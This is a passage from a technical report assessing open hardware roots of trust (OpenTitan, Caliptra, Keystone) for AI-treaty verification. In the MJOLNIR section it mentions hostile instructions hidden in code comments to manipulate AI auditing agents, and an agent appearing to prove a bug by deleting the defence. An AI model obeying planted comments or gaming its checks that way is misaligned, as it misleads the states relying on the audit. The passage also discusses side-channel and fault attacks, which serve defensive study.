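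A life-cycle controller determines which functions are available at each stage of the chip's life. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a new chip starts in the RAW state, where it can only move on to testing, and that requires a secret token that is the same for every device. Chips in normal use are in the PROD state. DEV allows some debugging, and RMA is for faulty chips that customers have returned. The OTP records the moves into PROD, DEV and RMA, so nobody can reverse them.

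### From ROM to owner firmware

OpenTitan divides authority over the chip between two parties. The Silicon Creator is the company, or group of companies, that manufactures, packages and tests the chip and gives it its first identity. The Silicon Owner is whoever holds the keys for the firmware that does the chip's actual job. At every start the chip runs their code in a fixed order:

1. The ROM runs first. It loads the creator's public keys from OTP, checks that nobody has altered them, and verifies the signature on the next stage.
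2. ROM_EXT, the ROM extension, is in flash, and the creator can replace it with a newer signed version. It verifies the owner's firmware and limits what that firmware can reach.
3. The owner's firmware takes over, starting with a small bootloader. In a verification chip, this stage would contain the program that checks the rules of the agreement.

OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* specifies two kinds of signature for the creator's code, one conventional and one that should withstand quantum computers. The factory fills the key slots, and the creator can later revoke a key but cannot write a new one into a used slot.

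Nobody can rewrite the ROM, so the designers kept it simple. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* now describes a way to load patches for it, mostly in the factory and afterwards only in rare emergencies. A verifier would want every patch to appear in attestation.

The key manager follows the same order as the boot. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* sets out a longer version of the DICE calculation, in which a one-way function F produces three keys in turn:

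K1 = F(root key, hardware secret, ROM hash, life-cycle and debug state, device number, OTP hash)

K2 = F(K1, creator seed, ROM_EXT hash)

K3 = F(K2, owner seed, hash of the owner's settings and firmware)

The chip makes a separate pair of attestation keys from each result, so a verifier can see roughly where a change happened. If the prover swaps the owner's firmware, only K3 changes. A new ROM_EXT changes K2 and K3. If someone moves the chip from PROD to RMA to use its test functions, all three change, so the chip can no longer sign as it did before. Hardware also computes the hash of the ROM, which partly makes up for a DICE not measuring itself.

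The chip derives a second set of keys for encrypting stored data. These keys depend on fixed labels rather than hashes of the code, so that the owner doesn't lose its data with every update. As a result, a malicious ROM_EXT with the creator's signature and the right labels could probably decrypt the owner's stored data, even though attestation would reveal its presence.

### A treaty body as owner

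Ordinarily, the chip's owner also owns the data centre it is in. For example, Google holds the keys to the chips in its own servers. A verification chip would be in the prover's data centre, but the prover must not be able to choose its firmware alone. OpenTitan allows this separation because ownership of the chip depends only on who holds the keys.

OpenTitan's draft specification gives the owner four kinds of key. The owner key signs the configuration, a list of settings and of the owner's other keys. Application keys sign firmware, and the unlock and activate keys authorise the start and end of a transfer. To hand a chip to a chosen new owner, the parties do the following:

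1. The current owner signs an unlock command with its unlock key. The command names the new owner's public key and includes a random number from the chip, so nobody can reuse an old command.
2. The chip restarts. ROM_EXT checks the command and opens a page of flash for a new configuration.
3. The new owner writes its signed configuration to this page and restarts the chip. It then loads its own signed firmware.
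4. The chip restarts again and tries the new firmware. If this fails, it goes back to the old firmware and settings.
5. If it works, the new owner signs an activate command, and ROM_EXT locks the chip to the new owner.

A treaty body could take ownership of chips in this way before they were installed in a data centre, or two states could own them jointly. The specification suggests that an owner might store its key in an offline hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, and require several parties to approve each use. Joint ownership would also protect the prover, because no firmware could run beside its accelerators until its own experts had read and approved it.

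However, Petrie and Aarne want the device itself to count signatures from different parties, whereas Earl Grey checks the signature of a single owner. The two states would therefore have to trust the security module to refuse a request from only one of them. They would again need a device they both trust, but guarding one module together would be far easier than guarding a hundred thousand chips. They could also use the module just once, to sign a small bootloader that would require both states' signatures on everything it loaded.

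The configuration can hold several application keys, and any one of them is enough to approve firmware. If each state had its own key, as might seem fair, either could replace the program alone. The joint owner should therefore list only one application key and control it jointly.

The states would also have to choose an update mode. In the most permissive mode, anyone who steals the unlock key can start a transfer to a new owner. In NewVersion mode, the unlock key can't start a transfer, and the chip accepts only a newer configuration from the same owner. NewVersion seems the right choice for a treaty, although releasing the chips when the agreement ends would then require one more joint signature, and the chips would stay locked if either state refused to sign.

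Google presents ownership transfer as a way "to move away from co-signing", so that each customer controls its own updates. Rivals using OpenTitan for AI verification want co-signing, so they would have to add it.

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that a new owner has to trust the Silicon Creator but not any previous owner. This rule is sensible for second-hand equipment but isn't enough for a treaty, because the creator can sign a new ROM_EXT, the code that enforces the owner's rights. A creator working for one side could issue a version that ignored the joint owner's keys. The change would show in attestation, so a verifier would probably notice it afterwards, but the prover's secrets might already have leaked.

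The move to OTP keys partly solves this problem. The factory can install the keys of an owner who acts as "effective" Silicon Creator, so two states could order a special batch of chips and jointly control ROM_EXT too. They would still depend on the factory to install the right keys.

### Which parts stay closed

Google and its partners publish the RTL, the code for testing it, integration guidelines and reference firmware. By February 2025 this came to more than 1.5 million lines, including 500,000 lines of hardware code. lowRISC has also released provisioning software, which factories use to give each chip its identity. An outsider can therefore study nearly all of the chip's digital logic and much of how the factory prepares it.

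Nuvoton's finished chip also contains the kinds of blocks that lowRISC describes as typically closed. In Earl Grey these do important work:

| Part | What it does in Earl Grey | What a dishonest version might do |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue circuits (the "analog sensor top") | supply the clocks, reset signals, raw random noise and various sensors | produce predictable random numbers or ignore an attack |
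| Flash memory | holds ROM_EXT, the owner's firmware and secret seeds | return altered code after the signature check |
| OTP memory | holds the root key, the creator's public keys and the life-cycle state | report a false state or keep a secret readable |
| Cell library and layout | turn the logic into physical shapes | add or change gates |

The open circuits limit some of these dangers. The flash and OTP controllers scramble data before storing it, which makes the stored values hard for a malicious memory block to interpret or forge. The risk from the noise source is harder to limit, because the health checks in Earl Grey's published digital wrapper can detect a broken source but not a carefully rigged one.

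### Who puts in the keys

Every attestation from the chip depends on the root key, and OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* allows two ways of creating it. In the injection process, a server on the factory floor generates the chip's secrets, encrypts them, and sends them to the chip. In the self-generated process, the chip makes its own secrets from its noise source, and the server only signs a certificate for the resulting public key.

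Rival states should prefer to have each chip generate its own secrets, because the server then never has a copy, although the chip's noise source must still be unpredictable. Even then, anyone with the server's signing key could generate a key pair on a laptop and certify it as belonging to a genuine OpenTitan chip, without learning any real chip's secret.

To avoid trusting the foundry or the packaging company with these secrets, OpenTitan relies on a hardware security module attached to the server and on a way for the server to recognise genuine chips. In the process described in OpenTitan's *Provisioning System*, the factory gives each chip an authentication secret while it is still on the wafer. After packaging, the factory disables the test and debug connections before setting the permanent secrets. The chip signs its certificate request with a key derived from the authentication secret,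 and the server checks this signature before issuing the certificate.

Device Provisioning assumes that the foundry and the packager do not collude to defeat this check. The assumption is reasonable for Google, which can choose suppliers with separate interests. It is much less reasonable for a state if both companies operate in a rival's territory, because the rival government could order them to collude. The specification also does not disclose the details of the authentication function.

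A treaty could improve on the standard procedure without changing the chip much. Each state could bring its own server and signing key to the factory, and verifiers could accept only chips with certificates from both states. If each chip generated its own secrets, the servers would receive only public keys. Inspectors from both states could also watch the process, although they could not see whether the silicon contained the right circuits.

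The second generation, Earl Grey 2, may also help because, according to its datasheet, its attestation keys depend partly on a seed that the owner provides. A factory that had kept the original secret would also need this seed to forge a report. If each state contributed half of the seed, neither could supply the whole seed alone.

### What the tests show

Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run every night, and that code coverage and functional coverage are both above 90 per cent for the individual blocks and for the whole Earl Grey design. Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run at least once, and functional coverage is the share of planned behaviours that they have tried.

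These figures are strong evidence that the tests catch mistakes, but weaker evidence against sabotage. A hidden circuit could activate only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. Even if each of the 40,000 nightly tests tried a million different numbers, trying all 2^64 would take about 1.3 million years. Code coverage is more useful here because the code behind the trigger would be reported as never having run. But with coverage just above 90 per cent, almost a tenth of the code could be unexecuted for innocent reasons, and a reviewer would have to examine all of it.

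These tests also miss ordinary mistakes. MacDonald and colleagues recently used AI agents to find three bugs in ROM_EXT and five in Earl Grey's top-level RTL, and the maintainers confirmed all eight.

Simulation cannot show how a real chip responds to a laser, so Google and lowRISC turned to Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied security research. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests on engineering samples and production chips. The evaluators assumed a very strong attacker with physical access to the device, much like a state that has verification chips in its own data centres.

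They exposed the silicon by chemical etching and precision milling, then looked for the sensitive areas by recording the faint light that working transistors emit. They tried to extract keys by side-channel analysis and to disrupt the chip with laser and electromagnetic pulses. Their targets included the Ibex core, the memories, the encryption circuits and the large-number accelerator. lowRISC wrote special firmware for the tests.

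Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures, which will benefit future versions of the chip. That suggests the evaluators found real weaknesses. Neither account lists them or gives the success rate of any attack or the time and equipment needed to extract a key. A treaty negotiator would want these numbers, because it matters a great deal whether a prover can break one chip in a month or a thousand.

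There are two other reasons for caution. The laboratory site is certified at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluation, but that certificate does not cover the chip. Fraunhofer AISEC has also joined the OpenTitan coalition as a testing partner. It is still a separate institution with a reputation to protect, but a rival state would probably not accept its findings as final.

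A government laboratory could repeat the published experiments and add its own, because the catalogue of side-channel and fault tests is open source and Nuvoton sells the chip. This would be harder with a proprietary security chip whose design is secret.

*SYNFI* (2022), an academic study of OpenTitan's defences against faults, warns that an open design also helps attackers find weak points, so engineers must verify the defences rigorously. It simulated faults in the netlist rather than the RTL because many defences consist of duplicate logic, which synthesis programs tend to remove. The study found serious weaknesses in the encryption block, which had no protection against faults at the time, and contributed fixes to the project. It also confirmed that the life-cycle controller's defences were adequate. lowRISC hosts the SYNFI tool, so the study was not entirely independent of the project.

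### Five answers for Earl Grey

| Audit question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Openness | Yes for the digital design, its tests and much of the firmware. No for the analogue blocks, memories and layout. |
| Correctness | Well tested by commercial standards, but reviewers are still finding bugs. |
| Fabrication match | Not shown. |
| Physical protection | Extensive defences and a serious laboratory evaluation, but no public figure for the cost of a successful attack. |
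| Binding | Suitable for checking a computer's boot firmware, but not for observing an AI accelerator's work. |

None of the tests above compared Nuvoton's silicon with the published RTL. A valid certificate shows that the factory endorsed the chip's key, and Fraunhofer AISEC's optical images helped to locate important blocks. Both could miss a few extra gates. The risk is realistic because researchers have already placed a Trojan in an Ibex core.

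The chip also cannot match the published files exactly. The hardware secret that goes into K1 is a set of values that the creator builds into the gates before manufacture, and publishing them would reveal the secret. An inspector who compared the chip with the files would therefore find differences that only the creator could explain. For a treaty chip, the two states could agree to use a public value in place of this secret and rely on the other secrets.

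Binding is the larger problem. Earl Grey can sit between a server's processor and the memory chip that holds its boot firmware, and check that firmware when the server starts, but it cannot monitor what the accelerators do afterwards. Petrie and Aarne's network-card design would have to encrypt at least 800 gigabits a second. Even if Ibex did nothing but move 32 bits on every cycle of its 100-megahertz clock, it would handle only 3.2 gigabits a second, 1/250 of that rate.

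Earl Grey's memory is also too small. At 28 bytes per accelerator, the operation log would fill the chip's working memory at about 4,700 accelerators and its entire flash at about 37,000, leaving no room for firmware. The chip could still hold the keys and sign the reports in a larger device, but a faster circuit would have to do the measuring. Inspectors would then have to audit that circuit and its connection to the chip.

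OpenTitan also has a version called Darjeeling, which lowRISC describes as a subsystem for use inside a larger chip. The chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. A Darjeeling block built into an accelerator would be hard to disconnect but could still be a decoy.

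## Caliptra: an open root of trust inside data-centre processors

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into a larger chip, such as a server processor or an AI accelerator. Earl Grey, by contrast, is a separate chip on the circuit board, so its signals travel along wires that someone can reach. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry consortium that maintains Caliptra, warns in the Caliptra specification that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat a separate root of trust by inserting a device into such wires. The attacker would have to work inside the silicon to do the same to Caliptra.

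AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, and CHIPS Alliance took over the open-source implementation in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Anyone may contribute code or build the block into a chip without paying. However, a committee of the four founders decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to the project slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Any three of these American companies can therefore change the official design. The licence lets other governments keep a copy of a version, and a treaty would probably need a fixed version anyway.

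### A small block with a narrow job

CHIPS Alliance kept Caliptra small so that competing chipmakers could agree on it, and it asks them to use the published code unchanged. According to the specification, the block occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, on chips that can measure hundreds of square millimetres. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the fullest version, where cryptography takes up about 62 per cent of the area. A government's engineers could realistically review the whole block, but not the accelerator around it.

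Each chipmaker adds its own memories, noise source and fuses (the one-time-programmable memory that holds the secrets). Google reports that engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra. Reusing parts saves work, but a flaw in a shared part would affect both designs, so two states that used one design to check the other would have a less independent check than they expected.

MacDonald and colleagues describe three boot stages:

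1. The ROM checks the signed list of firmware and compares the next two stages with it.
2. The First Mutable Code, or FMC, is the earliest stage that an update can replace. It derives the DICE identity of the next stage.
3. The Runtime stays active and carries out commands from the rest of the chip.

The commands arrive through a mailbox, a shared area of memory where the host chip leaves a request and collects the reply. The Runtime accepts more than 100 commands. Caliptra's hardware controls access to the mailbox, but the firmware has to decide whether a particular sender may issue a particular command. Programmers can make a mistake in this check for any of the commands.

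Caliptra lets a chip's owner burn 32 bytes of its own random numbers into the fuses, and the chip then derives a new identity from them. Like the owner seed planned for Earl Grey 2, this protects against a factory that kept the chip's original secret. The feature would suit two rival states, which could each supply half of the bytes. They would have to supervise the process closely, because CHIPS Alliance warns that someone with the original secret could register a false identity during this step.

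Caliptra also requires two signatures on its firmware, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. This is closer to what a treaty needs than OpenTitan's single owner. If an American company sold an accelerator to a Chinese data centre that held the owner key, neither country could change Caliptra's firmware alone. An American chip in an American data centre would have the same protection only if China held the owner key. In both cases, the chip's fuses must contain a fingerprint of the owner key. Otherwise, Caliptra accepts whichever owner key comes with the firmware and only reports it.

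### What the attestation covers

Caliptra's certificates cover its own firmware, the owner key, and whether anyone has enabled debugging functions that could expose data on the chip. Caliptra also stores fingerprints of the host chip's other firmware, but the host may have computed these itself.

In passive mode, the host chip's boot code computes a fingerprint of each program and sends it to Caliptra before running the program. Caliptra signs whatever fingerprint it receives, so malicious boot code could send the fingerprint of an approved program and run a different one. In the newer subsystem mode, Caliptra itself checks the firmware of a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit, before that processor may run it. The unit then requests Caliptra's authorisation for the remaining firmware. A verifier therefore has to trust less closed code than in passive mode.

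Neither mode covers what the accelerator does after it starts. An accelerator with the same approved firmware could run a customer-service chatbot or train a model above the treaty limit, and the certificates would be identical. The same is true of proprietary attestation. NVIDIA describes its own as proof that a GPU (the most common type of AI accelerator) is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

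Caliptra could still support workload reports. Its DICE Protection Environment (DPE) can derive keys for other components on the chip. If one of those components ran a program that counted training operations, Caliptra could measure the program and sign its reports. The verifier would then know which program had produced a count, but not whether the count covered all of the accelerator's work.

The industry is at least discussing the subject. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a panel in its October 2026 conference programme on how Caliptra and other hardware could provide "end-to-end attestation of AI workloads". The panel focused on moving models and data into untrusted environments, which concerns customers more than inspectors.

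### Which accelerators contain it

No maker of AI accelerators appears to have publicly said that a shipping or announced product includes Caliptra. This is surprising, since two of the biggest makers helped found the project and its specification lists accelerators among the intended hosts.

After the 2022 launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Google and Microsoft would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every computing, networking and storage chip supplied to their data centres. According to the 2025 specification, both companies have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD has committed to using it in its server products. Mains (2026), in *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, reports widespread adoption in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, but does not mention accelerators. One product with Caliptra built in is Axiado's chip for controlling and securing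 servers.

Among accelerators, AMD's are the most likely to contain Caliptra. When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 accelerators in July, it advertised secure boot and encrypted links between chips. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* adds that the leading model has a silicon root of trust and supports a standard attestation protocol. Caliptra would fit this description, but so would a proprietary root of trust. A treaty negotiator should assume that the accelerators already in data centres do not contain Caliptra until their makers confirm otherwise.

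### AI agents as auditors

Caliptra is a good test of whether publishing a design makes it correct, because experts had examined it several times before any AI system did. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes a security review that Microsoft commissioned before version 1.0. Later versions went through an audit scheme run by the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) reports that independent firms also carried out formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a circuit has specified properties. The project also publishes its tests and coverage reports.

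In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues published the results of MJOLNIR, a system of AI agents they built to audit roots of trust. They ran it on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, which is open firmware for a chip that checks the firmware of a server's other components before they start. CHIPS Alliance announced OpenPRoT, the youngest of the three projects, in 2025 as a companion to Caliptra.

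MJOLNIR divides the work between agents with different instructions:

1. A Project Expert reads the documentation and code, then summarises the boot stages, the trust boundaries and any defences that look like mistakes.
2. Source File Auditors each examine one file and report possible bugs. They can search the rest of the project and put questions to the Project Expert.
3. A Deduplicator merges reports with the same cause.
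4. An Adversarial Reviewer tries to reject each remaining report. It may not rate a bug as exploitable merely because it cannot find some piece of code.
5. Another agent writes a test to demonstrate the bug and runs it on the project's own simulators.
6. The Adversarial Reviewer examines the test and its output.

An automatic check rejects demonstrations that alter production code, because an agent could otherwise appear to prove a bug by removing the defence against it. The agents also receive a threat model of at most 90 lines, which states what an attacker can do and what the chip must protect.

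This background information improved precision, the share of findings that are real bugs. On Caliptra's Runtime firmware with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash, all 24 of the complete system's findings were real. Precision fell to 76 per cent without the threat model and to 80 per cent without the Project Expert. Single agents using the same model reached 67 to 79 per cent. States that publish a verification chip should therefore publish its design assumptions along with its code.

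### Sixty-four findings, and how to count them

The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs:

| Code | Lines | Scans | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra Runtime firmware | 12,500 | 9 | 37 |
| Caliptra control-unit ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 1 | 9 |
| Caliptra DPE | 14,300 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenPRoT services | 7,800 | 1 | 10 |
| OpenTitan ROM_EXT | 1,300 | 1 | 3 |
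| OpenTitan Earl Grey, top-level RTL | 23,500 | 1 | 5 |

The 37 findings in the first row include repeats, because several scans could report the same bug. MacDonald and colleagues used approximate matching to group the 24 Gemini 3.8 Flash findings into 16 separate issues. The 64 findings represent roughly 43 to 54 different bugs, depending on how much the other models' findings overlap with those from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The total probably leaves out many real bugs, because the maintainers labelled only 12 of about 68 findings from a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

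"Security-relevant" is also a broad label. It covers missing defences that an attacker could exploit only with a further capability, such as physical access, and bugs that merely make the root of trust unavailable. A flaw could count as security-relevant without anyone demonstrating an attack on a real chip.

Across three AI models, precision on the Runtime firmware ranged from 83.3 to 100 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon was right in 10 of 12 sampled findings and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 3 of 3. The perfect score is weak evidence of high precision, because a system that was right only 37 per cent of the time would get three out of three once in 20 attempts.

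When at least two maintainers labelled the same finding, they agreed on whether it was a bug 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself. MacDonald and colleagues checked the code for the 26 disputed findings and judged 20 to be real bugs. Excluding the disputed findings doesn't lower the complete system's score with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but two states would need to agree on a definition of a bug before they could share a list of bugs.

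MacDonald and colleagues ran a test with known answers on Caliptra's core firmware as released in March 2026. By late October, its maintainers had fixed 34 security-relevant bugs present in that release. The fixes came after the training cutoffs of the two models tested, so the models could not have remembered them. MJOLNIR found 17 of the bugs with Gemini 4 Argon, the better of the two models, while the best single agent using that model found 12. MJOLNIR's 17 included all five bugs serious enough to have a public security advisory and 12 of the 22 that maintainers had fixed without one, but none of the seven missing hardening measures.

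Fifteen of the 34 bugs were errors such as missing authorisation, faulty authentication, faulty signature checking, and changes to data between a check and its use. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors but does not ensure that only authorised parties can issue a command.

Dozens of security-relevant bugs remained in the public code after several rounds of expert review, and the best AI audit missed half of the known ones. But publication allowed outsiders to find and report the bugs, which would have been much harder with a closed design.

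### Cheap audits for both states

One MJOLNIR scan of Caliptra's Runtime firmware cost about $180 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $31 with Gemini 4 Argon, which processed less text. Scanning all six targets once with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost less than $600. The tool is open source and also works with AI models that run on a government's own computers, so China could audit a chip without sending anything to an American company. But MacDonald and colleagues tested only Gemini and Claude models, and a local model might perform worse.

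Repeated scans found surprisingly different bugs. Five scans with Gemini 3.8 Flash reported 25 separate issues, of which only three appeared in every scan and 16 appeared in just one. Ecologists use a similar pattern to estimate how many species a survey has missed. With 16 issues seen once and five seen twice over five scans, their usual formula gives

missed issues ≈ (4/5) × 16² / (2 × 5) ≈ 20

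Running the same model more times would probably produce reports of at least 20 more issues. Switching models also helps, because 36 of the 44 issues that three models reported were each reported by only one of them.

This helps two states that want to remove bugs from a design together. If each scan has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular bug, 20 scans will find it 99 per cent of the time. If the chance is only 1 per cent, 100 scans would still miss the bug more than a third of the time, but 100 scans with Gemini 4 Argon would cost only about $3,100.

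On average, about three of the nine issues in each scan appeared in none of the other four. This also helps a state that wants to find a flaw and keep it secret. One state could scan the chip four times, repair everything it found, and still expect its rival's next scan to turn up something new. The rival might use such a flaw to forge reports from its own data centres or to steal secrets from the first state's.

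MacDonald and colleagues argue that the benefits outweigh the risk of abuse, because attackers can already use general-purpose models and maintainers can now catch bugs before release. Three projects run MJOLNIR on proposed code changes, and it has examined more than 800 of them in four months. The argument is convincing for commercial firmware that its maintainers update regularly, but weaker for a treaty chip, where both states must approve each update and one may want a particular flaw to remain.

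A rival state that had helped to write the design might also try to manipulate the AI agents auditing it, for example by hiding instructions in code comments. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code does not attempt this. Removing all comments before a scan would be a simple precaution, though it would also remove useful explanations.

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to examine part of an open accelerator design from Nvidia. In simulation, 30 of 31 test requests reached their destinations without any check of the sender's privileges. This may be harmless, because the surrounding chip could block unauthorised requests earlier. A verifier studying Caliptra would often face the same uncertainty, since the chip around it is usually closed.

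### Flaws that nobody can patch

An update can replace Caliptra's FMC and Runtime because they are in rewritable memory. The factory builds the ROM's contents and the circuits described by the RTL into the silicon, so a mistake in either is permanent in every chip of that version. Later firmware can sometimes avoid a faulty circuit, but it cannot undo what happens before it starts, including a failure in the ROM's signature check.

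Any RTL bug that predates Earl Grey's design freeze is in every chip of that generation. MacDonald and colleagues have withheld the details while maintainers work on fixes, which will only help future chips.

Caliptra is part of the accelerator, so replacing it means replacing the accelerator, whereas the parties could replace a small, separate chip such as OpenTitan on its own. A prover that learned of a serious hardware flaw in its own machines would therefore have a strong financial reason not to disclose it.

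Rival states should therefore do most of their auditing before anyone makes the masks. Each could scan the design privately with several AI models, and the two could fix the bugs they reported and repeat the process until new scans found very few. A state could still hide its best discovery, but it would risk the other state finding and repairing the same flaw. After manufacture, a hidden hardware flaw could remain useful for the chip's whole life.

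### The audit questions for Caliptra

| Audit question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Openness | Yes for the block's RTL, firmware and tests. No for the memories, fuses and noise source that chipmakers add, and usually not for the host chip. |
| Correctness | Heavily reviewed, but reviewers continue to find many security-relevant bugs. |
| Fabrication match | Not shown. The specification leaves foundry integration to the chipmaker. |
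| Physical protection | Harder to reach than a separate chip, but the specification excludes attacks that open the package. |
| Binding | Physically close to the accelerator's circuits, but it measures firmware and not AI workloads. |

Caliptra's limited physical protection is a serious problem for a treaty, because a prover that keeps the accelerators in its own building could open the package. Caliptra's designers did not try to prevent this, so the flexHEG enclosure would have to. CHIPS Alliance does consider attackers who disturb the chip or measure its emissions from outside. It strongly recommends countermeasures against them but does not require them. In June 2026, it announced lockstep operation for the processor core that Caliptra uses, along with new side-channel defences.

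Caliptra's gates, like Earl Grey's, contain a secret, in this case the key that unscrambles the value in the fuses, so the finished block cannot exactly match the public files. An inspector would also have to find the quarter-square-millimetre Caliptra block inside a much larger proprietary chip before starting to rule out a decoy.

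## Sanctum and Keystone: open enclaves on RISC-V

OpenTitan and Caliptra can show which firmware a machine started with, but someone still has to check the records of what the machine did, which a prover will not want to hand to a rival. With an enclave, the records could be checked inside the prover's own data centre. The two states would agree on a program that reads the records and releases only an agreed answer, such as "no training run exceeded 10^26 operations". Without an enclave, the prover could use its own operating system to read or change the program.

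Companies normally use enclaves to hide data from the owner of a rented machine. Under a treaty, the prover owns both the machine and the data, so the enclave is mainly there to stop the prover from altering the program or its answer. It must also keep the key that signs the answer, and any random choice of what to check, secret from the prover. Petrie and Aarne's spot checks, for example, work only if the prover cannot predict the sample.

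The prover worries instead that the program will smuggle secrets out. An enclave doesn't prevent this, so the prover's experts would have to read the program in advance. They could also insist that the answer leave the enclave signed but unencrypted, so they could read it before passing it on.

### Sanctum's security monitor

Costan, Lebedev and Devadas (2016) at MIT designed Sanctum to improve on SGX, Intel's commercial enclave technology. Much of SGX is microcode, low-level processor code that Intel does not fully document, and they concluded that nobody outside Intel could properly analyse its security. Intel also excluded side-channel attacks, even those that need only software, from the threats SGX should stop.

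A designer who doesn't want to trust Intel's microcode can't just trust the operating system instead. Linux had over 17 million lines of code and more than 100 new vulnerabilities each year from 2012 to 2014. Formally verifying the 9,000 lines of seL4, a very small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying Linux would take about 38,000 person-years.

Sanctum therefore puts a much smaller program, the security monitor, underneath the operating system. The monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of C++ and runs in machine mode, the most privileged mode of a RISC-V processor. The operating system still allocates memory and processor cores to each program. The monitor only checks these allocations and rejects any that would, for example, give the same memory to two enclaves.

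Blocking other software from reading an enclave's memory does not hide which pages the enclave uses. An operating system normally keeps the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations, and the processor marks each page that the program touches. If a program reads one page when a bit of its key is 1 and another when the bit is 0, the operating system can learn the key without reading either page. Sanctum gives each enclave its own page tables, stored in the enclave's memory. Small added circuits ensure that these tables point only to the enclave's memory and that the operating system's tables never do.

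Programs can also spy through the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and that all the cores share. An attacker can fill part of it, let the enclave run, and then time its own reads. A slow read means the enclave used the same part of the cache.

Sanctum blocks this leak by dividing the cache between owners. Costan and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy computer that has 256 kilobytes of memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. Its cache has 512 compartments, called sets, which hold data in lines of 64 bytes. The address of a byte determines both its cache set and its memory region:

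set = ⌊address / 64⌋ mod 512

region = ⌊address / 4,096⌋ mod 8

| Address | Region | Cache set |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 64 |
| 36,864 | 1 | 64 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 128 |

The first two addresses compete for the same set, but they are in the same region and so have the same owner. Region 1 always uses sets 64 to 127 and region 2 uses sets 128 to 191, so an enclave that owns region 1 never shares a set with an operating system that owns region 2. Each core also has smaller private caches, which the monitor empties whenever the core enters or leaves an enclave.

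### What Sanctum costs and what it leaves out

Costan and colleagues estimate that Sanctum adds 0.78 per cent more logic gates and 1.9 per cent more flip-flops (one-bit storage circuits) to each core. The gates they itemise add up to more than their stated total and imply an increase of about 2 per cent, which is still small.

Enclaves run slower mostly because each one gets a smaller share of the cache. In simulations of a four-core processor, most memory-heavy test programs ran less than 3 per cent slower in an enclave with a quarter of the cache, and programs that mainly calculate did not slow down noticeably. The largest slowdown was 23 per cent, for one program in an enclave with an eighth of the cache.

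Sanctum's threat model assumes a software attacker who may control the operating system, start malicious enclaves and know the whole design. Sanctum also protects against an owner who loads a different monitor and lies about it. It does not cover physical attacks, hardware bugs, or timing attacks that exploit competition for memory bandwidth.

It also does not stop an operating system from refusing to run an enclave. This matters less for a treaty than for a business, because the treaty's verifier can treat a missing answer as a failed inspection.

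### Keystone and physical memory protection

A chipmaker has to add circuits to support Sanctum. *Keystone* (Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, that needs no changes to the processor core. The framework relies on physical memory protection (PMP), a standard RISC-V feature that lets code in machine mode open or close regions of memory to all less privileged software.

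Each core has a short list of PMP entries and applies the first one that covers an address. Keystone's monitor changes the list whenever a core switches between the operating system and an enclave:

| Entry, highest priority first | While the operating system runs | While the enclave runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's memory | closed | closed |
| Enclave's memory | closed | open |
| Buffer for exchanging messages | open | open |
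| All memory | open | closed |

Processors had at most 16 such entries when Lee and colleagues wrote their paper. With two for each enclave, a machine could hold seven enclaves at once, more than enough for a few checking programs.

Each Keystone enclave contains its own small kernel, called the runtime, in which the programmer includes only the functions that the program needs. The smallest runtime has 1,800 lines of code and the largest 3,600. The runtime, the monitor and the monitor's supporting code come to about 12,000 to 15,000 lines that the user has to trust, not counting the program itself. Two states could leave out file access and other unneeded functions, so their experts would have less code to audit.

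Lee and colleagues measured the following costs:

| Test | Effect |
|---|---|
| Calculation and memory benchmarks | less than 1% slower |
| Image recognition with nine small AI models | from 3% faster to 7% slower |
| Reading and writing files | about 36 to 41% less data per second |
| Dividing the cache (optional) | up to 128% more time |
| Keeping data on the chip and encrypting the overflow (optional) | from no slowdown to about 270 times as long |

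One benchmark in the last row had not finished after about ten hours. The largest AI model tested had 36.5 million parameters, and an enclave could use only one core at a time. Keystone is therefore much better suited to checking records than to running a large model.

The two designs also handle the signing key differently. Sanctum's monitor never computes with the key, because the timing might reveal it. A separate enclave with full cache protection does the signing instead. Keystone's monitor signs reports itself, and Lee and colleagues say it has no built-in protection against timing attacks. A cheating prover would want the signing key more than any other secret, so Sanctum's arrangement seems better for a treaty.

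### From creation to signed report

Suppose that both states have approved a small checking program and recorded its hash. With Keystone, an inspection could go as follows:

1. The machine starts. Its root of trust measures the monitor, creates a new attestation key and signs the measurement and public key with a secret in the hardware.
2. The prover's operating system copies the checking program into a free stretch of memory, writes its first page tables and asks the monitor to create an enclave.
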